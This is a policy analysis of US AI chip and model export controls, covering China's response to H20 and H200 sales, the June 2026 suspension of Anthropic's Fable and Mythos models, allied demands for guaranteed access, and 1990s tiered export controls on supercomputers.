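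## How China responded when limited sales were allowed

The United States has twice offered China an Nvidia chip that it had earlier blocked, first the H20 in July 2025 and then the much stronger H200 from December 2025. These offers are the closest available test of graded access for a rival. Neither required China to slow its AI work or open it to inspection, so they provide no direct evidence about conditional access.

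### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the thresholds of October 2023. It does about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

296 × 8 ≈ 2,370

The H20's TPP was below 2,400, where the lower band of controlled chips began. Its performance density, about 2.9, was also below the 3.2 that would have put a chip with its TPP in the other band, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence or a notice to BIS. The H20 had 15 percent of the H100's processing power, but its memory was about a fifth faster. The speed of running a language model depends heavily on how quickly the chip can read the weights from memory, so the H20 was much better at running models than at training them.

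Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of H20s, which earned Nvidia $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024, according to the Brookings commentary *Ball game’s over* (2026). After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent hurried to buy more to run DeepSeek's models.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department said it would grant the licences after all. In August Trump called the chip "obsolete" and announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

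By then the Chinese government had turned against the chip. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about security risks in the H20, noting that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location. Brookings says that Chinese officials told AI companies not to buy H20s. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025, a tiny fraction of what it had sold the year before, so Brookings's claim that it never sold any after the July reversal is slightly too strong.

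China's regulator objected to a chip because it might contain a location tracker. The complaint may have been a pretext, but it is still a problem for plans such as Belfield's, which would use security features inside chips to enforce an agreement. A certificate that could switch a chip off would be much more intrusive than a location tracker.

### The H200 offer

The H200 has six to seven times the H20's processing power. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications case by case. Besides the limits on performance, quantity and military use described earlier, BIS required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. Exporters also had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders.

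TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips had to enter the United States on their way to China, and the Treasury charged its 25 percent tariff on entry. An import tariff was probably safer legally than taking a share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each could buy up to 100,000, while King reports a limit of 75,000. At 100,000 each, ten companies could have bought a million chips, which matches McGuire's estimate of the maximum under the January rule.

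China had not bought any of the permitted chips by mid-May 2026, according to Brookings. Trump, who had just met Xi in Beijing, said this was "because they chose not to". His trade representative said chip controls had not been a major topic at the meeting.

### How many chips got through

Chinese officials began to relent in July, when they reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). The total might be fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for running finished models.

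On 14 July Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He also called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The first sizeable deliveries followed in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, and several other large companies later obtained similar numbers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

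At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, 10,000 H200s would take about nine and a half months to perform 10^26 operations. That makes them useful, but the chips ByteDance was reportedly renting in Malaysia together had about eight times as much processing power.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in early November that many more chips, about 600,000 H200s, were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports to the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough electricity to run them. If 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts, 600,000 H200s would need about 750 megawatts, not counting cooling.

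Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. It did not say how many chips it sold, but at about $30,000 each, a price consistent with what H200 servers cost in China a year earlier, the total would be about 80,000.

| Measure | H200s, about |
|---|---|
| McGuire's estimate of the US limit on sales to China | 1,000,000 |
| Combined allowance of ten companies | 750,000–1,000,000 |
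| Reported stock in Hong Kong | 600,000 |
| Reported total that Beijing might approve | Under 200,000 |
| Nvidia's sales in the quarter to 25 October, at $30,000 each | 80,000 |
| Reported deliveries to each of several large companies | 10,000 |

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because 600,000 chips at $30,000 each would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the sales Nvidia reported. The chips can't have arrived much earlier, because Kessler said in mid-July that very few H200s had reached either the mainland or Hong Kong. Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned most of the stock, or Nvidia may have recorded the sales in another country, where a server maker had paid for the chips. The sources could also be wrong about the number. Until it is clear who paid for them, the stockpiled chips are weaker evidence of Chinese demand than they first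 appear.

China gained far less computing power than critics of the January rule had feared. McGuire had estimated a 250 percent increase, assuming sales of a million H200s. If 80,000 reached mainland data centres, they would add about 7 percent to the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese factories were likely to make that year.

Chinese officials also restricted the sales, allowing H200s mainly for training. This let companies use American chips for the work that Huawei's chips do worst, while keeping the market for running models open to Chinese suppliers. Chinese developers could build better models, and Huawei lost few customers. That outcome was nearly the opposite of what some American officials had wanted, which was to make China dependent on Nvidia.

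### Nvidia's halt and the Shenzhen meeting

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and that its sales forecast included none. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, AsiaOne reports. Nvidia had several possible reasons: Beijing was still refusing large imports, BIS had restricted Chinese rentals the day before, and Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales for months, had resigned the previous week. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", which would be consistent with any of these reasons.

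Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later without settling the chip dispute. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) summarises the Chinese account of the meeting, which included a promise of more cooperation on AI. On 20 November Trump told reporters, "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go." He added that his administration was discussing an agreement with China but gave no details, according to AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026).

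Trump's remark sounds like Lutnick's "fourth best" policy without the aim of making China dependent. A president who wanted Chinese developers to rely on American chips would mind if none reached China. The terms could change again soon. Ng reports that the two leaders expected to meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### Distrust of American supply

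Brookings argues that the H200 offer came too late. Chinese companies had built services on the H20 before Washington blocked it. Chinese officials concluded that American suppliers were no longer reliable and expected Washington to cut off the H200 too if Chinese companies used it to make competitive models. If this is right, a similar offer might have succeeded before April 2025.

China's treatment of the H20 supports this view. The government could have used its 2024 energy-efficiency rules to keep the chip out, but it let companies install hundreds of thousands. As far as the public record shows, it began seriously discouraging purchases only after Washington had cut off the supply once. This also casts doubt on Rhodium's argument that the October 2022 controls had already ended any chance of selling to China. The government plainly disliked those controls, but it let its companies spend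 billions of dollars on American chips afterwards.

Rhodium could reply that the H20 was a stopgap for Chinese companies, which needed chips to run their models while Huawei could not yet make enough. In 2025 Huawei made far more than American officials had expected. The Chinese government therefore needed the H20 less around the time it gained new reasons to distrust the supplier, and either change could explain its refusal.

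Divisions within the US government may have added to the distrust. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing see disagreements inside Trump's administration as a cause of the November restrictions. If so, Xi has good reason to deal with Trump personally, but less reason to expect the rest of the government to keep Trump's promises.

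### A long-standing wish for self-reliance

China may instead have intended to exclude American chips as soon as it could manage without them, whatever Washington did. Brookings emphasises distrust, but it also gives a good example of such a policy. In the early 2000s China refused to let Visa and Mastercard process domestic payments while its own network, UnionPay, was still inferior, and merchants had worse service for years. Mastercard got a licence only in 2020 and handled its first domestic payment in 2024, by which time UnionPay could compete with it worldwide.

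China protected its domestic payment card industry even though the United States had not cut off its access to cards, so it did not need a broken promise to prompt it. But the comparison with chips is limited, because a slow card network is an inconvenience, while a chip shortage holds back technology that both governments consider vital to their security. China also had a payment network that could serve the whole country, if badly, whereas Huawei still can't meet demand for chips. These differences may be why officials approved some H200s for training instead of refusing them all.

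Brookings quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks large H200 purchases "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and make developers less interested in improving software for Chinese chips. If Chinese officials agree, they accept much of what Huang and Sacks said about the effect of American sales, and refused the chips for that reason. Their refusal would then be evidence that freely available American chips would slow China's effort to build its own. But it also shows that the United States can't bring this about just by changing its export policy, since the Chinese government can turn the chips away.

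### What Chinese companies wanted

Chinese companies seem to have wanted more American chips than their government would let in, judging by the prices they paid. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Servers with Blackwell chips, which remained illegal to export to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Growing demand for AI and American controls caused some of the increase, so it does not measure the effect of Beijing's restrictions alone.

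ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia graphics cards that comply with the export rules. The list price of the order was over $35 billion, at least twice what Nvidia earned from the H20 in 2024. The cards may not be delivered, and Chinese officials could block them too. Still, the companies were willing to spend heavily on American hardware well after their government had told them to avoid it.

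Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have another reason to prefer Nvidia. Brookings points out that Huawei competes with them in cloud computing and AI models, so buying its chips means depending on a competitor. Some of these companies are designing their own chips partly to avoid this.

Trump's remark that China "chose not to" buy the H200 is therefore true of the government but misleading about the companies. This distinction matters for proposals that rely on commercial demand to keep China on American technology. The refusal alone does not show why the government acted, because officials would have overruled the companies whether they distrusted Washington or had always wanted a domestic industry.

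China was also refusing American chips only within its borders, while its companies rented better ones abroad. King's figures suggest that these rentals added a quarter or more to China's computing power. If so, it is hard to accept Brookings's view that offshore computing is marginal and that the Chinese and American AI industries have separated. Tan thinks the rentals also made Beijing feel less dependent on the chips Washington was offering.

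### Evidence that could decide between the explanations

The November restriction on renting helps test why Beijing refused the chips. If Beijing now lets the chips in Hong Kong into the mainland, it probably refused them earlier partly because companies had a better alternative abroad. If it keeps them out even though renting has become harder, its long-standing wish for self-reliance becomes a more likely explanation. Distrust is a weaker reason to refuse chips already in Hong Kong, because Washington can't easily take them back. Some distrust would remain, because buyers would still depend on Nvidia for repairs and software updates.

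If Congress guaranteed sales of a certain grade of chip for five years, China's response would show more clearly why its officials refused the H200. If they feared another cut-off, they should approve more imports under the guarantee. If they wanted a domestic industry regardless, the guarantee would make little difference, and imports would fall as Huawei solved its memory shortage. But Congress is moving towards tighter limits, so such a guarantee is unlikely soon.

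Chinese government records could also help. Instructions from before April 2025 to phase out the H20 by a certain date would suggest that Washington's reversal was not the main cause. If officials first discussed a ban after the reversal, distrust would be a more likely cause. Public statements are less useful, because a government that wants to protect its own chipmakers has a reason to blame American unreliability.

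Even with such records, it would be hard to isolate the effect of any one policy because too much changed at once. The H20 was freely available until April 2025, blocked until July, and then subject to a 15 percent charge. The H200 came five months later with far more computing power, a 25 percent tariff and new conditions. Over the same period, Huawei increased its production and Chinese companies rented more chips abroad. No two stages differ in only one respect, and there is no other rival of China's size for comparison.

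The H200 episode mainly tested whether China would accept the chips. It provides little evidence about whether access reduces racing, because China received so few of the chips Washington offered. China already had computing power equal to roughly 2 million H100s, so about 80,000 more chips could not have visibly affected spending on chip factories or how carefully Chinese companies test their models.

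The H20's first year is more useful for that question, since China bought the chip in large numbers and American policy towards it stayed fairly stable. In May 2024, during these purchases, the Chinese government set up the third and largest phase of its national chip fund, worth about $47 billion. It might have spent more without the H20, and the fund covers many kinds of chip besides those for AI. But China was still increasing its investment in domestic replacements while its companies could buy a limited grade of American chip without a licence.

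## Whether states rely on access that can be withdrawn

China may have refused the H200 because its officials expected Washington to cut off the supply again. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models, including for users in America's closest allies. Their reaction is good evidence of how states treat a service that a foreign government can end.

A government that can switch off a service has leverage over anyone who relies on it, which gives users a reason to pay for a substitute. *Sovereign by necessity*, a University of Surrey study from August 2026, compares frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions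 of dollars. Europeans kept using GPS, but most phones now use several systems at once, so a cut-off would do less harm.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the government about it.

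At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

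The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working exploit, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. *Redeploying Fable 5* also says that the Commerce Department's own AI testers judged Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

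On 26 June the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos. It lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but refused harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to some future models, and computing power for testing them.

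Most foreign users lost little, because Fable had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models still worked. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals had suddenly lost Fable, but few hospitals can have come to depend on it by then. Some businesses did have to stop work mid-task. The order mattered more because it showed that one letter from Washington could remove a model from allied countries within hours.

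### The letter and the list of trusted partners

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used these letters to block chip sales to China, but never to restrict access to a running AI model.

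Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the letter cited two legal grounds. One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce applied this regulation to every foreigner in the world.

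It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software does not. The law treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights or code. Commerce could argue that distillation lets users extract the technology from the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument, because the regulations let companies give foreigners in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

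A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the order a week later, so a ruling was no longer urgent.

The exemption of 26 June covered organisations that Commerce had listed in an annex, as well as the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (letter quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access first. A French government agency outside the list therefore could not use Mythos, even though a French engineer at a listed American company could.

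The diffusion rule had sorted buyers mainly by country and left API access open to everyone. Grading by user lets officials judge the organisation that will have the model. But Commerce had published no criteria, so an organisation left off the list could not know what would qualify it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in a similar way that week, starting with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

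Access to Mythos remained selective after the order ended. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which carries an Axios report, describes plans to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

### What allied governments asked for

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France three days after the order. They discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use the most advanced American models. President Emmanuel Macron argued that broader access was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). That same week, he also promised more money for France's AI industry in case cooperation failed (Newsday, 2026).

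In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, signed in Washington. His main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but he did not get one, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*. France had dropped its objections to joining after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American export controls, for example on ASML's chipmaking machines. The EU therefore kept control over such exports, its strongest means of retaliation.

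The EU joined within weeks of the shutdown, even though European governments distrusted American supply. They still wanted more of it because no other ally could offer comparable chips and models.

### Which plans came before June

Politicians in several countries responded to the shutdown by calling for "sovereign AI", meaning national control over the models, computers and data a country depends on. However, most of the large programmes began before the order, and governments had spent only part of the money they announced.

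| Programme | Start | Money |
|---|---|---|
| UAE investment in AI, at home and abroad | Early 2024 | About $148 billion reportedly deployed |
| UK public computing | January 2025 | £2 billion committed; capacity grew about tenfold in the first year |
| EU's InvestAI, including "gigafactories" | February 2025 | Target of €200 billion |
| UK support for domestic AI firms | April 2026 | £500 million investment phase |
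| EU technology sovereignty package | 3 June 2026 | Target of €422 billion over ten years; financing not settled |
| Extra French funding for AI | Promised 17 June 2026 | No amount reported |

The EU presented its sovereignty package nine days before the order, so the shutdown can't have caused it. But European officials were already worried about a cut-off. Presenting the package, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said one aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over critical systems, according to *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026). Germany, France and the Netherlands had already moved parts of their public sector off Microsoft's products.

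Europe's dependence on the United States limited how far the EU's tech sovereignty package went to reduce that dependence. Nolan reports that only about 10 percent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief* (Blancato, 2026) reports that the European Commission had also softened its plans to favour European suppliers, to avoid more tension with Washington.

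After the order, a German member of the European Parliament proposed that middle powers pool their computing capacity, and by October the EU and Canada were preparing a partnership. Some reports also described a shift towards open models. In July CEPA, a Washington think tank, said that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers, including Chinese ones. In October Reiners thought that cheap Chinese models might be irresistible. Neither source gives the number of customers who switched because of the shutdown, and the low price would have attracted some of them anyway. Public budgets take longer than six months to change, so it is too early to measure how much spending the order caused.

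### What independence costs

The Surrey study separates training frontier models from running capable models on a country's own computers. It considers training out of reach for nearly every state, while a useful ability to run models costs far less:

| Form of independence | Approximate cost | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Over $1 billion per training run by 2027, on a cluster costing $3–5 billion | Against losing any foreign model |
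| Running open or licensed models on national computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Against losing a foreign service |
| Adapting an open model to a national language or field | Under $10 million per model | Against neglect by foreign companies |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Against being unable to judge or use models |

The cost of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, so a country that paid for one would soon have to pay much more for the next. This limits the comparison with Galileo, which could stay useful without its cost growing that fast. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts.

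A cut-off leads mostly to the cheaper precautions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company would lose $10 million if its AI service were cut off for 18 days, and a tested fallback costs $500,000 a year. The fallback is worth buying if the chance of a cut-off is above 5 percent a year. One surprise shutdown could easily raise a manager's estimate from 1 percent to 10. Even at 10 percent, though, a state spending $5 billion a year on its own frontier models would have to avert a $50 billion loss for insurance alone to justify the spending.

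The fallback also weakens the next threat. If the fallback can do 80 percent of the work, a second shutdown costs the company $2 million instead of $10 million.

How well a fallback works depends on the task. Kimi K3 is close to the best American models on many benchmarks, but British and American government testers found it far behind them at cyberattacks. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged step 28.5, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary users would see a smaller difference. Still, a government that wanted Mythos to find weaknesses in its own networks could not fully replace it with K3.

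Running K3 also takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips. At the $30,000 per H200 assumed earlier, the chips alone would cost about $1.9 million, and a national service would need many such installations.

Most of those chips would come from Nvidia. The Surrey study cites an index of national AI programmes in which about 70 percent of projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. A state that builds a national data centre therefore stops relying on a service that Washington can cut off within hours, but it still relies on foreign suppliers when its equipment eventually needs replacing. The United States keeps some leverage, but that leverage takes years to have its full effect.

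### Making access harder to withdraw

A customer can ask for a notice period in its contract, and HSF Kramer advises companies to review their contracts and contingency plans. But Anthropic could not have given its customers notice in June without breaking the law. A contract can at most provide a refund or help with moving to another service, neither of which reduces Washington's leverage. Using two American suppliers protects against an order aimed at one of them. The Surrey study recommends suppliers in different countries instead, plus an open model that the customer stores locally and tests regularly.

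Governments could instead negotiate guarantees with each other. The study proposes standing agreements like those for energy and defence supplies, with published grounds for restriction, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. Reiners thinks the US government should guarantee European access, partly to keep buyers away from Chinese technology. Chavez thinks the US government can't promise never to cut allies off, but can set clear rules and eventually put them into law. Chavez seems right, since no president is likely to give up the power to stop a model that is helping an enemy attack American networks.

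Clear rules would leave Washington that power and mainly stop it from threatening to withdraw access in unrelated disputes, such as those over tariffs. An administration that values being able to make such threats has a reason to refuse clear rules, which may be why Viola returned with nothing.

Advance notice is hard to arrange. A thirty-day notice period would have lasted longer than the June order, but a restriction delayed that long could not stop an attack already under way. A more practical guarantee might require officials to restrict a dangerous function before they restrict whole countries. Anthropic's new filter, for example, blocked one technique for users everywhere. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for intermediate options like this. But the filter took about two weeks to develop, so officials who feared an immediate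 attack might still want a brief suspension.

Running models locally reduces the supplier's control the most. The United States cannot switch off an open model on a Polish government server, though it can still withhold newer models and chips. A closed model licensed to run locally would also keep running, but its developer would have to trust the host to protect the weights. Open models could become harder to obtain, since China could stop publishing its best ones and the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open models in July. The Surrey study therefore advises governments to store the weights they already have.

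Allies may want to settle this soon, because the next cut-off could be easier for Washington. In June, an order aimed at foreigners also cut Americans off from both models, which gave the government a strong reason to end it. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If companies can reliably tell foreign users from American ones, a future order could apply only to foreigners and last much longer.

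### From allies to China

The June order took little access from China directly, because Anthropic already barred Chinese-owned companies. Suspicion of China was still part of the reason for the order. Tech Policy Press reports that US officials feared groups in China could use advanced American models to attack critical infrastructure. Allied users lost access partly because Anthropic had no quick way to keep others out.

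China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that the United States could offer China highly controlled access to Mythos in exchange for restraint. But British and French users lost Fable within hours, and Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that any access China received would be even less secure. Such distrust can be enough to make a state keep building its own AI.

Unlike most allies, China can train leading models and make some of its own chips, so distrust of American supply could lead it to spend much more on a rival programme. A Dutch ministry with the same distrust may store an open model and go on buying Nvidia chips. Europe's mild response may therefore be a poor guide to how a capable rival would react.

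But European governments had more trust to lose than China did. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, and Reiners also calls the fears overblown. An ally can accept that explanation and keep relying on the access. China already expects hostile controls, so one more broken promise would probably change its plans less than the first did.

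Washington also did not ask European governments to give up anything in return for Fable. They could use the model and still fund European alternatives, whereas a conditional offer would require China to choose between the two. The UAE is a closer parallel, since it accepted limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for American technology, but it had no frontier programme comparable to China's to give up.

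China might still get more dependable access than a friendly country if it can threaten to retaliate. The EU asked for a guarantee as an ally and received none. When China restricted rare earths in 2025, the United States suspended its new export controls for a year. A similar threat could protect a deal over rented chips or models, as long as each side could hurt the other quickly and neither had found a substitute.

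## What earlier graded controls on computers and nuclear technology show

In January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers for exports of high-performance computers, which scientists used for weather forecasts, aircraft design and weapons research. China was in the third tier, and its civilian buyers could import fairly powerful American machines without a licence. The 1996 scheme is therefore a closer precedent for graded access to a rival than the diffusion rule, which still denied China access outright. Civil nuclear trade is another precedent, because suppliers sold reactors and fuel to countries that accepted inspections but mostly withheld the technology for enriching uranium.

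### Four tiers of computers

Officials measured each machine in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress (now the Government Accountability Office), describes the tiers of 1996:

| Tier | Members included | When exporters needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | Never |
| 2 | Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
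| 3 | 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users; from 2,000 for military users |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya | Exports essentially prohibited |

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), officials assigned countries to tiers using six criteria, including their weapons programmes, their own export controls and their relations with the United States. Israel was a close US partner but was in the same tier as China and Russia, presumably because, like India, it had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

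The rules depended on the customer as well as the country. A Chinese oil company could buy a 6,000 MTOPS machine without a licence, while a Chinese weapons laboratory needed a licence for a 2,000 MTOPS machine. At first, exporters had to work out which kind of customer they had.

### Why the limits kept rising

The limit for civilian buyers in the third tier rose quickly:

| Announced | Limit without a licence (MTOPS) |
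|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a 27-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every 15 months. The main reason was progress in ordinary processors. In August 2000 the Clinton administration set the limit just above the 26,000 MTOPS of an eight-processor computer it expected to be widely available within months. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that Intel's Itanium chip prompted the 2002 increase. One Itanium scored 6,500 MTOPS, close to the 1996 limit, and a popular server with 32 processors scored 190,000.

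The limit therefore followed what the computer industry was about to mass-produce, not what China could make. In 1998 GAO put China's own machines at about 2,500 MTOPS. A rule like the SCALE Act's, which would cap exports at 110 percent of China's best mass-produced chip, would have set the limit at 2,750 MTOPS or less. But China claimed 13,000 MTOPS for its newest machine, and American officials could not confirm it, so they would have had to set the limit using figures that differed by a factor of about five.

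Companies also pushed for higher limits. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) describes how the industry lobbied Clinton during the 1992 campaign and his first year in office. The security analysis was incomplete. A 1997 law required the president to consider every militarily important use of computers up to each new limit. GAO counted 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report covered only 22.

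BIS has loosened its limits on AI chips at a similar pace. The TPP at which it presumes denial of licences for exports to China rose from 4,800 in October 2022 to 21,000 in January 2026, doubling about every 18 months. Chips below the new limit can still need a licence.

### What inspectors could check

Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters took over much of the screening, and some officials and companies told GAO that the industry could not reliably distinguish civilian from military customers in China.

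An IBM subsidiary illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the United States demanded the computers back, but after two years of negotiation Russia agreed only to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. The United States did recover a Sun Microsystems computer in 1997 that had reached a Chinese military research institute.

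Congress responded that year by requiring exporters to give notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Officials also had to visit these machines after delivery. They could confirm where a computer was but not what it was being used for. Experts from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that an owner could easily conceal a computer's use. Inspectors could have examined the computer's internal records, but that would have been costly and intrusive.

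China allowed no visits by American inspectors until June 1998. In January 2002 a US official testified that about 700 inspections were overdue, some of them for machines too old to matter, and that China had denied access to advanced computers with possible military uses. Britain, France and Germany also kept American inspectors out, though they did the checks themselves and reported the results. Any agreement that makes chip sales depend on inspections could meet the same resistance, even from allies.

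Engineers in the 1990s were working on technical alternatives. One was an operating system that would stop working unless the manufacturer updated it on schedule. The renewable certificates that Belfield proposes for AI chips would work in much the same way. By 1994 nobody had shown that such tools were cheap, reliable and hard to get around.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

GAO concluded in 2000 that the controls were "ineffective" because they applied to individual machines. A buyer could link ordinary computers into a cluster and divide a problem among them. Clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time.

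In April 1998, staff at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, built a cluster of nearly 38,000 MTOPS in four days. It cost $150,000 and used 70 processors, each contributing only about 540 MTOPS, far below any limit for China. Researchers in India had also built clusters.

Los Alamos officials told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Some military problems are also hard to divide among separate processors.

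AI training can be split efficiently across many chips, so clusters matter for AI controls too. BIS has partly accounted for them with its performance-density measure and its limit on renting from linked data centres.

Clusters are a less serious problem for AI controls than they were for computer controls in the 1990s, though. Ordinary desktop processors were then good building blocks for supercomputers, and factories made millions of them. A developer matching a large H100 cluster with uncontrolled chips would need many more chips, more electricity and a great deal of networking equipment.

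### Whether India and China built less

India's supercomputer programme grew out of American refusals. The United States let India have one Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, under strict conditions. Cray then built a second machine for the Indian Institute of Science, but US officials argued for two years about safeguards, and the deal collapsed in December 1992. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reports that India instead spent $10 million, the price of the Cray, on developing a computer called Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers. India had a working machine within about three years, and by 1993 the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, though far behind Cray's best. Universities in Canada, Britain and Germany bought Params.

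Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group opposed to nuclear exports, said the outcome "vindicates our policy", arguing that the United States should not supply a weapon just because the buyer can make an inferior one. Cray's trade director complained that the government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Both had a point, but the refusal kept India from getting a supercomputer only for a short time.

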